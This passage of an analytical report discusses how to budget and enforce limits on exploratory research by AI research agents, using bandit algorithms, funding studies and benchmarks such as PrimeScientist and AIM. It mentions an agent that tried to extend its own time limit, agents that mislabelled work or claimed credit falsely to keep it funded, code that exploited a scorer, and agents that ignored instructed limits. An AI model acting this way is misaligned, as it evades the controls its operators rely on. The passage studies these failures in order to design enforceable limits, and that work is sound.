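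Hindsight also raises a problem for judging a tier by its best results. It found that a better weapon system came from combining a hundred or more advances, most of them insignificant alone. Together they were worth more than the sum of their separate values, and the study found no simple way to divide the credit. If AI research works similarly, an operator who looks only for a spectacular result could close a tier that was supplying many small, necessary advances.

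### Several judges, or none

Some of the important scientific contributions in Project Hindsight came from people who were not recognised experts. The investigators found a common pattern in a sample of these cases. A researcher and his peers knew of each other's work but disagreed about which approach was worth pursuing. The researcher broke away, found money elsewhere and turned out to be right. The report concluded that every field needs several sources of funding.

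The sample contains only dissenters who succeeded, so it can't show that dissenters are usually right. But the arithmetic still supports giving them more than one place to apply. If three reviewers each independently reject 60% of stepping stones, all three will reject the same one only 21.6% of the time. Worthless lines of research also get three chances, so each reviewer needs a separate, limited budget. Second and third opinions add little if the reviewers share the usual bias against novelty or are copies of one model.

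In a partial lottery, reviewers remove proposals that are unsound or unsafe, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants for exploratory work this way, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't choose between proposals of similar quality.

Suppose 40 proposals include two stepping stones, and the operator can fund ten of the proposals. A plain lottery would fund 0.5 stepping stones on average. If reviewers first discard half the proposals, with a 90% chance of keeping each stepping stone, a lottery among the rest would fund 0.9 on average. Reviewers who chose all ten themselves would beat that only if they had more than a 45% chance of picking each stepping stone. Random selection would give 25%, and reviewers who disliked unfamiliar work could do worse.

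So a lottery makes sense where reviewers can recognise bad proposals but can't rank the decent ones, which is mostly true of the far tier. In the near tier, reviewers have more evidence to judge by, and drawing lots would ignore their useful judgement.

A lottery doesn't guarantee variety. If 15 of the 20 surviving proposals are versions of one idea, ten random winners will include, on average, seven or eight of those and two or three of the other five. The operator would spend 300 units on three or four distinct ideas. Drawing one proposal for each idea would fund all six for 180 units. Human applicants rarely submit many variations of one idea, because each application takes weeks to write. An AI system can write a thousand overnight, so the operator would have to enter each idea only once, however many proposals describe it.

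Lotteries also let a funder compare winners with losers without worrying that the winners were better to begin with, because chance decides which of the acceptable proposals win. The study of HHMI investigators had to approximate such a comparison with statistical weights.

### Where the comparison with funders breaks down

Funders commit money for years partly because laboratories have to hire people and buy equipment. An operator can move compute from one line to another in minutes, or save a stopped line's files and resume it later. This makes staged release much easier and wrongly stopping a line less damaging, provided somebody later has a reason to reopen it. But it also removes a protection against impatience, because an operator can close the whole far tier immediately, whereas a funder who loses patience after three months usually has to wait for the grant to run out.

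Copying changes the value of a discovery. Manso points out that exploration is worth more in a team, because everyone can use what one member finds. If one of $n$ agents tries the new method while the rest use the familiar one, and all of them adopt it after a success, his condition becomes

$$q > \frac{p}{1+n(s-p)}.$$

With the same values as before, the threshold falls from about 38.5% for one agent to 12.5% for ten. A large group of copies can therefore justify trying methods with a much lower chance of success than a single researcher could. But only one copy needs to try each method. If all ten tried the same unlikely one, the group would give up the familiar method's returns ten times instead of once.

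An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, which weakens the case for applying the human evidence on tolerance to it. In Manso's model, if neither kind of work is a burden to the worker, the worker's interests no longer conflict with the employer's. The agent then needs no incentive to explore, and only a bandit problem remains, which is how to divide trials among options whose rewards can be learned only by trying them.

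Training could reintroduce the conflict. An agent trained with rewards for quick improvement could learn to prefer safe work, much as the subjects paid for their results in every period did, and a prompt that permits failure might not undo the habit. We can't tell from the lemonade experiment whether this happens, but researchers could adapt its design by training otherwise similar agents with rewards for either early or late results and seeing which ones look beyond their starting strategy.

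The hardest part of research funding to reproduce may be the large community of researchers who could use a result. A funder can support a strange project without knowing what it is for, because thousands of other researchers may later come across the result. The ferrite engineers of the 1940s, for example, could draw on crystal chemistry that nobody had produced for them. In Project Hindsight, about 300 organisations contributed new knowledge, and more than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system. The report also suggests that undirected science has a major benefit through undergraduate education, since engineers arrive already knowing Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. A failed project may still have trained somebody, whereas an AI agent keeps nothing from a failed line of research unless it can read the files later or its developers train on them.

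A private research system may have no outside readers. If half of its stepping stones go unread, the value at which exploration becomes worthwhile in the model doubles from 600 units to 1,200. Before adding more far lines, an operator might do better to use some compute for agents that search old results for uses, or to publish the harmless results so that other people can search them.

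## Schedules that shift effort as results come in

In a portfolio, the operator changes a tier's budget only after many of its lines have finished. A schedule can move compute after every trial, towards work that has produced high rewards and away from work that hasn't. Off-goal research that starts to produce rewards can then grow beyond any share the operator would have reserved for it, and research that fails uses less compute. But a schedule can respond only to the rewards it receives, and a stepping stone in the model produces none until its 30th unit of compute.

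### Four rules for the bandit problem

The theory behind these schedules comes from the bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. A gambler has a limited number of plays and several machines with unknown average payouts, and each play gives information about one machine only. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, measure performance by regret, the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best option. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best option's average reward and option $i$'s, and $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the algorithm chooses option $i$ in $n$ trials, then the regret, leaving out chance variation in the rewards, is

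$$R_n = \sum_i \Delta_i\, T_i(n).$$

An algorithm is learning only if its regret grows more slowly than the number of trials. Suppose an agent has two ways to speed up a training algorithm, one that succeeds on 50% of trials and one that succeeds on 40%. Each trial of the worse method then loses 0.1 successes on average.

With constant random exploration, the agent picks a method at random on 10% of its trials and uses the one with better results so far on the rest. Half of the random trials go to the worse method. This loses about 5 successes in 1,000 trials and 50 in 10,000, because the agent keeps experimenting long after it has identified the better method.

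With explore-then-commit, the agent tests each method 100 times and uses the winner from then on. It loses 10 successes during the test and picks the wrong method about 8% of the time, which brings the average regret to about 16 over 1,000 trials and 85 over 10,000. A longer test makes the wrong choice less likely, but the best length depends on the gap between the methods, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

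UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer introduced in 2002, needs no separate test period. It tries every option once and then always chooses the one with the highest index,

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times it has been tried and $t$ is the number of trials overall. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as an option gets more trials and slowly grows while the option waits.

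Successive halving is meant instead to find one good option. It splits the compute budget equally across rounds, divides each round's share equally among the remaining options, and drops the worse half after each round.

| Rule | How regret grows over $n$ trials | What it assumes about rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Constant random exploration | In proportion to $n$ | Averages stay the same |
| Explore-then-commit | With $\ln n$ if the designer knows the gap, roughly with $n^{2/3}$ otherwise | Averages stay the same after the test |
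| UCB1 | With $\ln n$ for fixed gaps | Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and averages stay the same |
| Successive halving | Usually judged by its final choice instead | Early scores rank the options correctly |

The guarantees matter less for research than the table suggests. For two options whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$, the usual bound on UCB1's regret after $n$ trials is $8\ln n/\Delta$ plus a small constant. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, this bound exceeds the loss from always choosing the worse option until about 7,100 trials. A research agent may make only a few dozen attempts in a run.

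### One off-goal line under UCB1

Suppose a system has 1,000 trials of one unit each, and that UCB1 divides them between the assigned goal and one off-goal line, which pays nothing for its first 30 trials. The line's average reward is zero, so its index consists only of the bonus. UCB1 keeps the two indices roughly equal. If goal work pays an average of $m$, the number of trials $n$ that the line gets therefore satisfies

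$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 1000}{n}} = m + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 1000}{1000-n}}.$$

| Average reward from goal work | Trials for the off-goal line |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 77 |
| 0.5 | about 36 |
| 0.7 | about 21 |
| 0.9 | about 13 |

The more successful the system is at its goal, the fewer trials it gives to everything else. At 0.5, the line gets its 30th trial a little after the middle of the run, in time to show whether it is a stepping stone. At 0.9, it gets about 13 trials, less than half of the 30 it needs. UCB1 never drops an option permanently, but at 0.9 the line would get its 30th trial only after more than 170,000 trials, so a run of 1,000 effectively drops it.

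Some impatience is justified when goal work yields more, because each off-goal trial then means a larger loss. In the model, a stepping stone has to be worth more than 300 units to justify exploration when goal work yields 0.5 per unit, and more than 540 when it yields 0.9. But UCB1 doesn't weigh this larger loss against what the line might be worth, so it gives 13 trials both to a line that will turn out to be worth 600 units and to one that will turn out to be worth 6 million.

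The result also depends on how the designer scales rewards to fit between 0 and 1. If the designer shrinks all rewards so that a stepping stone worth 1,000 units counts as 1, a unit of goal work counts as only 0.001. UCB1's bonuses are then much larger than the difference between goal work and no reward, so with the goal and 20 off-goal lines, it would divide the 1,000 trials almost evenly, about 48 for each. Every line would finish, but off-goal work would take 95% of the compute. On the original scale, where goal work has a reward of 0.9, the same 20 lines would get about 13 trials each, or about 257 in total, and none would finish.

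### Why stepping stones break the assumptions

The other rules have similar trouble with late rewards. If 10% of 1,000 trials go to lines picked at random from 20, each line gets about five units and none finishes. Successive halving with 16 lines and 480 units has four rounds of 120 units. Each line gets 7.5 units in the first round, and the eight survivors get another 15 each in the second. After those two rounds, the rule has dropped 12 lines. No line has reached the 30 units it needs to produce a result, so those cuts are effectively random. Only four lines finish, yielding 0.2 stepping stones on average, although 480 units would have been enough to finish all 16 and find 0.8.

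Explore-then-commit does better if it tests each line for long enough. At 30 units per line, it finishes all 20 lines, as a 60% share would. At 29, it spends 580 units and finds nothing, so it works only if somebody already knows the payoff lag.

Even a rule that waited long enough might credit the wrong line of research. A bandit algorithm credits each reward to the option it just tried, but a stepping stone's value usually shows up in the score of a later line, just as 3M's weak adhesive proved useful in a bookmark. A stepping stone may also produce a reward only once. After a large reward, a bandit algorithm would keep putting effort into the line that produced it, when it might be better to pursue the research that line made possible.

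Regret measures how far a system falls short of the best option on a fixed list, so it doesn't account for the value of stepping stones, which add new options. A system that always chose the best of its original options would have zero regret, even if it missed every discovery that could have given it a better one.

### Exploring above a floor

Another approach is to protect the goal's returns instead of fixing the amount of exploration. Wu and colleagues describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They call this a conservative bandit. If $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the familiar option, the total expected reward must satisfy

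$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{at every time } t,$$

where $I_s$ is the option chosen at trial $s$ and $\alpha$ is the fraction the company can afford to lose.

In the model, each unit of goal work returns 1. With a 90% floor, a 30-unit line that returns nothing can't finish until the system has done 270 units of goal work, because the floor after 300 units is $0.9 \times 300 = 270$. Alternating between the line and goal work doesn't let it finish any sooner. Over the whole run, the floor permits three lines that return nothing, which gives a 14.3% chance of finding a stepping stone. A 10% share also permits three, but the system can start them immediately. With a floor above 97%, not even one line can finish within 1,000 units.

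The simplest algorithm, BudgetFirst, uses the familiar option until it has accumulated enough reward to offset the worst losses exploration could cause, and then explores freely. Conservative UCB alternates between exploring and using the familiar option. At each trial it finds the option with the highest index and calculates a pessimistic estimate of the total reward after trying it. It tries the option if that estimate stays above the floor, and otherwise uses the familiar one. The estimate counts an untried option as worth nothing, so how promising the option looks doesn't affect how long the algorithm must wait before it can try it.

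Ordinary UCB algorithms have a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{nKL}$, where $K$ is the number of alternatives and $L$ grows slowly with $n$. Wu and colleagues proved that Conservative UCB adds a term of order $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to this regret, while BudgetFirst multiplies it. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case. Halving the permitted loss doubles the extra term, so a very strict floor adds a lot of regret, but a moderate one adds relatively little over a long run. In simulations with one better alternative and three worse ones, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as an unrestricted algorithm.

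This guarantee applies to expected rewards and allows a small chance of failure. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets the floor on rewards the algorithm has actually collected, for settings such as health care and investment where even a loss from bad luck is hard to tolerate.

An advantage of a floor over a fixed share is that it doesn't limit side work that earns at least 90% as much reward as the goal. The disadvantage is that one large success can remove the limit on all side work for the rest of the run. If a line finishes at unit 300 and the system credits it with 1,000 units, the total rises to 1,270. The floor for the entire run is only 900, so all of the remaining 700 units may go off-goal. An inflated estimate of one result would have the same effect. An operator could prevent this by counting only checked rewards, or by keeping a ceiling as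 well.

The floor also assumes that the familiar option will keep producing good results. In a deceptive problem it doesn't, and a floor based on earlier results would prevent exploration just when it was needed.

### Exploring more when progress stalls

*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes an early schedule that responds to stalled progress, used to train neural networks that control simulated robots and play Atari games. The method makes many small random changes to a network and moves it in the direction of those that scored well. The score gives weight $w$ to reward and $1-w$ to novelty. The search starts with $w = 1$, so only reward counts. If performance doesn't improve for a set number of generations, the program lowers $w$ to favour more novel behaviour. It raises $w$ again when performance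 improves.

Conti and colleagues tested the adaptive version on a simulated humanoid learning to walk, a task without an obvious trap. Ordinary search by reward beat both novelty alone and an equal mixture of the two. The adaptive version did about as well as ordinary search, so keeping exploration in reserve did not detectably hurt performance on this task. They also report that their novelty-based methods escaped traps where ordinary search got stuck, including on a version of the walking task with an enclosure in the robot's path.

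Stalled research is harder to detect. Fork-and-flush's developers abandoned a similar trigger because small improvements kept resetting its timer. FML-Bench's AdaptiveSearch, a 2026 method for AI research agents, still uses the idea. It refines one solution until progress stalls, then switches once to searching several branches.

Like UCB1, these triggers use exploration as a remedy for failure at the goal. They never let a system that keeps making progress follow up an unrelated result, even when doing so would set it back least.

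### A schedule driven by the remaining budget

PrimeScientist reduces exploration as its budget runs out, regardless of how well the work is going. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a research agent can propose far more experiments than it has the budget to run. The paper mainly compares the system with AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's loop in which one agent changes a program, runs an experiment, keeps or reverts the change, and repeats.

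PrimeScientist stores complete research plans in a tree, where each child is a modified version of its parent. Each plan contains a question, an experimental design and a way of carrying it out.

1. A language-model agent called the reflector writes the first plan from the task's instructions.
2. The program starts at the top of the tree and works down, choosing among branches at random but favouring those with higher values.
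3. If it reaches an untested plan, a coding agent carries out the experiments and the task's evaluator scores the result.
4. If it reaches a plan that already has a score, the reflector studies the results and proposes up to three substantially different variants.
5. The program updates the branch values and repeats until it has used its allowance of tokens, which covers both agents.

A branch's value $Q$ is the average score of the tested plans in it. The program chooses a tested branch with probability proportional to $Q^{\alpha}$, where

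$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right)$$

and $r$ is the share of the budget left. With two tested branches worth 0.6 and 0.4, the choice changes as follows.

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the stronger branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 69% |
| 20% | 5 | 88% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 98% |

The reasoning is that an early experiment can inform many later choices, while one at the end matters only for its own result. The rule affects untested plans more. Their weight is $(Q_{\text{parent}}\sqrt{P})^{\alpha}$, where $P$ is the reflector's guess, from 0 to 1, of how promising the plan is. At the start of the run, a plan with $P = 0.49$ and a parent worth 0.6 has a 41% chance of being selected over a tested sibling worth 0.6. In the last tenth of the budget, its chance is about 3%.

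Yu and colleagues tested the system on FIRE-Bench, which has agents try to rediscover published findings about AI and compares their conclusions with the originals. Each run used GPT-5 and a budget of 1.5 million tokens. Over 12 tasks, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average and AutoResearch scored 0.702. PrimeScientist averaged 13.3 complete cycles of coding, experiments and analysis per task, and AutoResearch averaged 27.0.

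One task was to explain why independently trained networks learn to classify the same images first. It closely resembles the study of networks' shared mistakes that counted as a detour in the earlier example. PrimeScientist began with repeated training runs that scored 0.689. It then explored label noise and network architecture as rival explanations in separate branches, and scrambling the structure of the images in the architecture branch raised the score to 0.857. AutoResearch needed 30 attempts to reach the same score, while PrimeScientist needed 12. The schedule supported these experiments because they raised the task's score, but they would have scored nothing if the assigned goal had been a faster training algorithm.

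The averages make the main result look stronger than it is. Each system ran only once per task, and PrimeScientist did better on six tasks, the same on two and worse on four. One task, on whether a model's answer depends on the order of multiple-choice options, accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain (1.000 against 0.429). Without that task, PrimeScientist averages 0.753 against 0.727.

A second benchmark, AutoLab, shows the same pattern on tasks such as making programs run faster. PrimeScientist led 0.482 to 0.443 over eight tasks, but the two systems were level at about 0.505 on the seven where both scored above zero. When Yu and colleagues repeated six of the tasks three times each with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the averages were 0.4363 and 0.4359. PrimeScientist again needed fewer attempts, 21.6 against 28.4. The reduction in attempts looks more reliable than the gain in quality.

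Making fewer attempts didn't save tokens, because both systems had the same token allowance. In an analysis of the AutoLab runs, planning took 38% of PrimeScientist's tokens. Using tokens on planning to run fewer experiments is worthwhile if each experiment ties up expensive machines, since the token budget doesn't include machine time. When the token budget is small, planning can hurt results. On a database task with 250,000 tokens, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 and AutoResearch scored 0.52. PrimeScientist led only at 750,000 tokens and above.

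Yu and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing plans while keeping the rest of the system the same. One alternative, UCT, applies the UCB1 index at each branch point in the tree.

| Rule for choosing plans | GPT-5, 8 tasks | GPT-5-mini, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent follows the remaining budget | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Always the highest value | 0.563 | – |
| UCT | 0.551 | – |
| Random choice (exponent 0) | 0.546 | 0.502 |
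| Exponent fixed at 3 | – | 0.452 |
| Exponent fixed at 10 | – | 0.507 |

Such short runs were unlikely to reveal UCT's strengths. After ten trials split six to four between two branches, their exploration bonuses differ by about 0.2, so a branch that leads by that much still gets only six of the ten trials. The GPT-5 column again comes from single runs.

The fixed exponent of 3 did worse than both choosing at random and concentrating heavily on the best branch, which is odd because it lies between them. The adaptive exponent also stays between 1 and 3 for the first two-thirds of the budget, so most of the winning schedule resembles the setting that did worst. One possible explanation is that choosing loosely early and strictly late works better than a constant compromise. But each fixed setting had only two runs per task and the adaptive one had three, and on one task the two runs at an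 exponent of 10 had a standard deviation of 0.196. Noise seems at least as likely an explanation, in which case the adaptive rule's lead of 0.03 over an exponent of 10 could also be noise.

For work unrelated to the goal, the pruning rule matters more than the exponent. The program excludes a plan if its score is more than 0.05 below the current value of its parent's branch. If that value were 0.6, a plan that scored zero but uncovered something useful elsewhere would be excluded after one test, however much of the budget remained.

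### Exploring among clusters of ideas

Agentic Idea Manager (AIM) lets a language model decide how to balance exploring and exploiting. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) designed it partly to stop agents from settling on one group of similar ideas.

In each round, a model sorts every idea so far into clusters, such as memory layout or faster arithmetic, and ranks both the clusters and the untested ideas within them. For each parallel worker, it then decides whether to explore or exploit, both in choosing a cluster and in choosing an idea within it. A worker might try a low-ranked idea in the best cluster, or the most promising idea in a neglected one. The workers write and refine the programs, and the model uses the results to propose new ideas. The model also decides how many workers to run at once, since smaller rounds let it use new results sooner.

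Choi and colleagues give an example from a task of selecting training data for a language model. Two workers received ideas from the top-ranked cluster. The worker with the top-ranked idea scored 0.119, while the worker with the fifth-ranked of six scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far. Exploration looked worse in another run, where a low-ranked idea from an untried cluster scored 0.450 while another worker reached 0.889. A worker assigned to explore may also still receive a top-ranked idea. This happened in one first round, when the model gave an exploring worker the top-ranked idea in its cluster. Its stated reason was that there were no scores yet.

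AIM has no formula for reducing exploration, but the model's choices generally shifted towards exploitation as a run went on. Its rankings of clusters also correlated fairly well with later scores, averaging about 0.71 over five tasks. This result is encouraging for work within a goal, though it covers only clusters that the system chose to test.

A separate auditor checks each program before its result can influence later choices. It discards the result if it is trivial, or if the code exploits the scoring program or doesn't do the assigned task. If the program does the task with a different method from the one proposed, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the code. In one case, the plan was to avoid a custom approximation of the exponential function, but the worker's program used one. Without the correction, the system would have recorded the good score as evidence for avoiding the approximation.

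Choi and colleagues ran AIM three times on each of ten AutoLab tasks and compared it with several other research agents. On the five tasks that involved speeding up ordinary programs, AIM averaged 67.0%, and the next best agent, ScientistOne, averaged 65.4%. On five longer tasks in model training and graphics-chip programming, AIM averaged 55.8% and ScientistOne 50.9%. About two-thirds of AIM's lead on the longer tasks came from the data-selection task. AdaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies its best programs, did much better than both agents on that task, scoring 82.7% to AIM's 61.8%. Choi and colleagues suspect that refining one recipe works better on this task than trying different ones.

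The researchers also tested AIM with parts removed, using a single task: speeding up a calculation called attention. The full system scored 90.5%. It scored 85.9% without the clusters and rankings, and 87.6% without the auditor. Without the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting, it scored 89.2%, a small difference given that there were three runs. Sorting the ideas by a standard numerical measure of similarity gave 83.4%, worse than not sorting them. A clear view of the available ideas may therefore help more than a rule for choosing between them, at least on this task.

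In the theoretical analysis, if one direction in 20 is competitive, trying 46 distinct directions is enough for a 90% chance of including at least one competitive direction. In the model, 46 directions would take 1,380 units, which is more than the whole budget.

PrimeScientist and AIM both optimise a fixed score, so they explore only within that goal. If a result were useful only for some other purpose, AIM's auditor would reject it as a mismatch with the task and leave it out of the lessons that guide later rounds.

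### Rewarding work that the score can't see

An operator could try to fix these schedules by giving off-goal lines of research their own reward. That reward could be information, measured by how much a result changes the system's predictions. AutoDiscovery, which Choi and colleagues cite as a related system, uses this kind of surprise measure to guide open-ended discovery.

In the UCB1 example with goal work at 0.9, an off-goal line would need an information reward of about 0.34 per trial to reach its 30th trial. With goal work at 0.5, it needs no extra reward. The right amount so depends on how well the goal is going, and too much would permanently divert the system from its goal. A system could also earn the reward easily by making poor predictions and then finding them wrong, or by measuring endless trivial facts. Having a separate model make the predictions would prevent the first problem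 but not the second.

Reuse is a closer measure of a stepping stone's value. The system could reward a line each time a later line uses its results. But if it counts opened files, ten worthless lines that open one another's files produce 90 cases of reuse. Even a count of only genuine uses would favour a handy plotting script over a discovery that only one later project needed. A stronger test is to repeat the later experiment without the earlier result and see whether it still works. That could take as much compute as the experiment itself, so an operator could run it only for a sample or for large claims.

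Delayed credit gives a line of research part of the value of later successes that build on it, even after the line has ended. PrimeScientist already does something similar, because a plan's descendants count towards its branch value, but that value is an average, which weakens the effect. If a plan and its first two variants score 0.2 and the third scores 0.9, the branch is worth only 0.375 and can rank below a rival that has never scored above 0.5. Using the best score instead would fix this example but would also reward lucky measurements.

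Delayed credit can be gamed by listing a line as a contributor to every success. If the operator assigns a fixed amount of credit to each success and divides it among the contributors, false claims can't increase the total, but they still take credit from the lines that earned it. A more basic limitation is that credit can arrive too late. If it takes 300 units to arrive after a 30-unit line ends, a line started after unit 670 of a 1,000-unit run gets none before the run is over. Delayed credit is therefore more useful for setting the next run's exploration budget than for keeping a current line going.

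A minimum trial length doesn't require anyone to estimate value. Once the system starts an off-goal line, the schedule can't drop it for lack of reward until it has used 30 units, although a reviewer can still stop it for safety. AIM applies a similar rule to within-goal work, giving each idea it selects a set allowance of program runs before judging it. In the UCB1 example with goal work at 0.9, this minimum adds about 17 units to a line that would otherwise have got 13.

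A system could game a minimum by starting more lines or by bringing back a failed one under a different name. The operator needs a combined cap on all protected lines and someone other than the system to decide whether a line is new. Like the test in explore-then-commit, a minimum fails if it is shorter than the payoff lag.

With a cap of 150 units, the system could finish five protected lines even when its work on the goal was going well. A schedule could still divide the other 850 units by the goal's score, which is what these algorithms do best.

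## Making the limits hold

A cap of 150 units does nothing unless something counts the units and can stop the work when they run out. Caps, fixed shares, checkpoints and portfolio tiers all need a meter for the resources the system uses, a rule for deciding which work counts as exploration, a stop mechanism that the system can't alter, and a record that a reviewer can check against the system's own account. Without a rule for what counts as exploration, a system could spend its whole budget on side work and report all of it as progress on the goal.

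### What a meter can count

The numerical model measures everything in units of compute, but a real system uses several resources at once, and a cap on one does not limit the others.

| What the meter counts | What a cap limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much the language models read and write | Training runs and simulations that the models start |
| Processor hours | Computation on the operator's machines | Services that run on other people's machines |
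| Elapsed time | How long a run lasts | How many copies work in parallel |
| Money | Everything the operator pays for | Free services, and extra use when prices fall |
| External actions | How often the system affects anything outside its own machines | How much each action can change |

PrimeScientist's budget counts only tokens. A plan to train a large network therefore uses little more of the budget than a plan to train a small one if both need about the same amount of code. Yu and colleagues note that an operator could convert the use of other resources into a common unit such as dollars, and they leave separate limits for each resource to future work.

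Their program also deducts an action's usage from the budget only after the action finishes. It starts nothing new once the budget is gone, but the last action can overrun. On FIRE-Bench, 13.3 attempts on 1.5 million tokens comes to roughly 110,000 tokens per attempt, including planning, so an overrun of one average attempt would be about 7% of the budget. That is tolerable for tokens, but an overrun would matter more if the last action were a long training run, or if 100 agents each started a last action at once. An operator can prevent overruns by deducting an action's maximum usage before it starts, stopping it at that maximum, and returning whatever it didn't use.

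When a run has two caps, one can end it before it reaches the other. Yu and colleagues limited each FIRE-Bench run to 30 attempts and 1.5 million tokens. AutoResearch reached 30 attempts on four of the 12 tasks, while PrimeScientist never used more than 16. On those four tasks, the cap on attempts may have stopped AutoResearch before its tokens ran out, so a fair comparison needs a record of which cap ended each run.

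Elapsed time is the easiest resource to measure because it requires only a clock. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a benchmark that gives an AI system called Albert up to 24 hours to investigate a virtual world. A 24-hour limit allows 24 machine-hours on one machine and 2,400 on a hundred, so it controls spending only if the operator also fixes the number of machines.

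It seems safest to cap several resources separately and stop a line when it reaches any of the caps. The drawback is that a line with unusual needs, such as a lot of processor time and few tokens, will stop early even when its total cost is modest.

### Deciding what counts as exploration

The numerical model assumes that everyone knows which lines of research are off-goal. In practice, a system can justify almost any question as a step towards its goal. For example, the agent assigned to speed up a training algorithm could describe its study of networks' shared mistakes as a search for examples that training can skip, and this might be true.

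Agents and operators can also mislabel goal work as exploration. If off-goal lines have a protected minimum of 30 units, an agent whose variation on the training algorithm is about to lose its budget can call it exploration to keep it running. An operator facing a deadline may be tempted to call ordinary goal work exploration to meet a 15% minimum on paper.

If the labelling rule recognises only half of the off-goal lines, the system will have used about 300 units on them by the time the recorded total reaches 150. If it can keep submitting proposals after that, the cap hardly restrains it. The operator turns down the proposals recognised as off-goal, with no penalty to the system, and the rest go ahead as goal work. Limiting the number of proposals, or deducting a little from the system's budget for each refusal, would prevent most of this extra off-goal work.

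Under a better rule, the agent states before starting a line of work what result would improve the assigned score, by how much, and after how much compute. A line without such a prediction counts as exploration, as does further work on a line that has used the predicted compute without improving the score. An agent can still make overly optimistic predictions, but the operator can compare them with the results and stop accepting them from an agent that is usually wrong. Something other than the agent has to apply the rule. A separate model could do the initial sorting, much as AIM's auditor checks whether a program does its assigned task.

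A stepping stone is hard to account for because its category changes once somebody sees a use for it. Suppose the system spends 600 units on 20 off-goal lines, and one of them yields a result worth 1,000. If the operator moves that line and its 30 units to the goal's account, exploration appears to have spent 570 units and found nothing. Repeated over several runs, this would make any exploration budget look like waste. Refunding the 30 units to the exploration budget would also let the system earn extra exploration by claiming that old lines had turned out useful.

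The operator can avoid both problems by keeping two entries for each line of work. The first is the label given at the start, which determines which budget the work counts against and never changes. The second, added later, records the use somebody found for the result. Any new work that builds on the result to advance the goal can count as goal work from that date.

### Instructed limits in a six-day experiment

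A limit may be only an instruction in the agent's prompt, or a separate program may enforce it whatever the agent does. In 2024, the developers of The AI Scientist reported that an early version had tried to extend the time limit on its own experiments. A more recent study shows how instructed limits can fail even when the agent doesn't try to get around them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not find the answers online, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

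One question, from what the study calls the Personas paper, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, and measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The other, from the TabPFN paper, was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when changes in the data make a type of model for tabular data less accurate, but ignores harmless changes.

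Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw and had $3,000 in API credits to pay for the language model, separate credits for graphics processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The researchers set a deadline of 120 hours and later extended it by 24. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any point.

| | Instruction or allowance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | No writing for the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient | The Personas agent settled on a method after 5 hours, having planned 42. The TabPFN agent committed to its main finding 40 hours early. |
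| API budget | $3,000, with encouragement to use what was left | One agent used just over a third and the other about 40%. |
| Outside reviews | Rules on how often to use AI review tools, and one paid review each | The agents ignored the rules on frequency, and only one used its paid review. |
| Length | Nine pages, with a separate limit for the abstract | Both papers ran onto a tenth page and exceeded the limit for the abstract. |

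The authors rejected both papers, scoring the Personas paper 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and both reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled the ones they had started with.

The agents ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses. They began with the most ambitious one, tried it on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, dropped it when the result was weak, and moved to something safer. Both abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither started again from scratch. After several failed attempts at a detector, the TabPFN agent argued that no such detector could exist and wrote that up instead. An operator would have counted this as goal work if they labelled work by topic, but not if they labelled it by the assigned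 product, a working detector.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism and received a lot of it. Their own review subagent never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. More frequent reviews would probably not have helped much, since the agents were free to continue with the same approach after each one.

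The exploration rule had two weaknesses that an operator could easily repeat. It controlled when the agent could start writing, but the agent could settle on a method long before that. A subagent could also waive the rule, so the system could exempt itself without outside approval. Even with a strict 48-hour minimum, the agents might have spent the extra time running more tests on data too weak to support a conclusion.

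In most of these failures, the agents explored, reviewed or spent less than the researchers wanted. The only upper limits they reportedly exceeded were on the length of the paper and its abstract. So we can't tell from the two main runs whether an agent would respect a spending cap when it wanted to spend more. The runs do suggest that compute reserved for exploration may go unused if the agent decides when exploration ends.

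### Whether the model or the scaffold was at fault

A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. If the scaffold, OpenClaw, caused the failures, a better one might fix them without a better model. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their coauthors whether a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

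OpenClaw may have contributed to these problems. A bug forced the researchers to reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times. Each reset erased some of the agent's memory, which could easily make it forget its instructions. But the Personas agent had much the same problems despite fewer resets.

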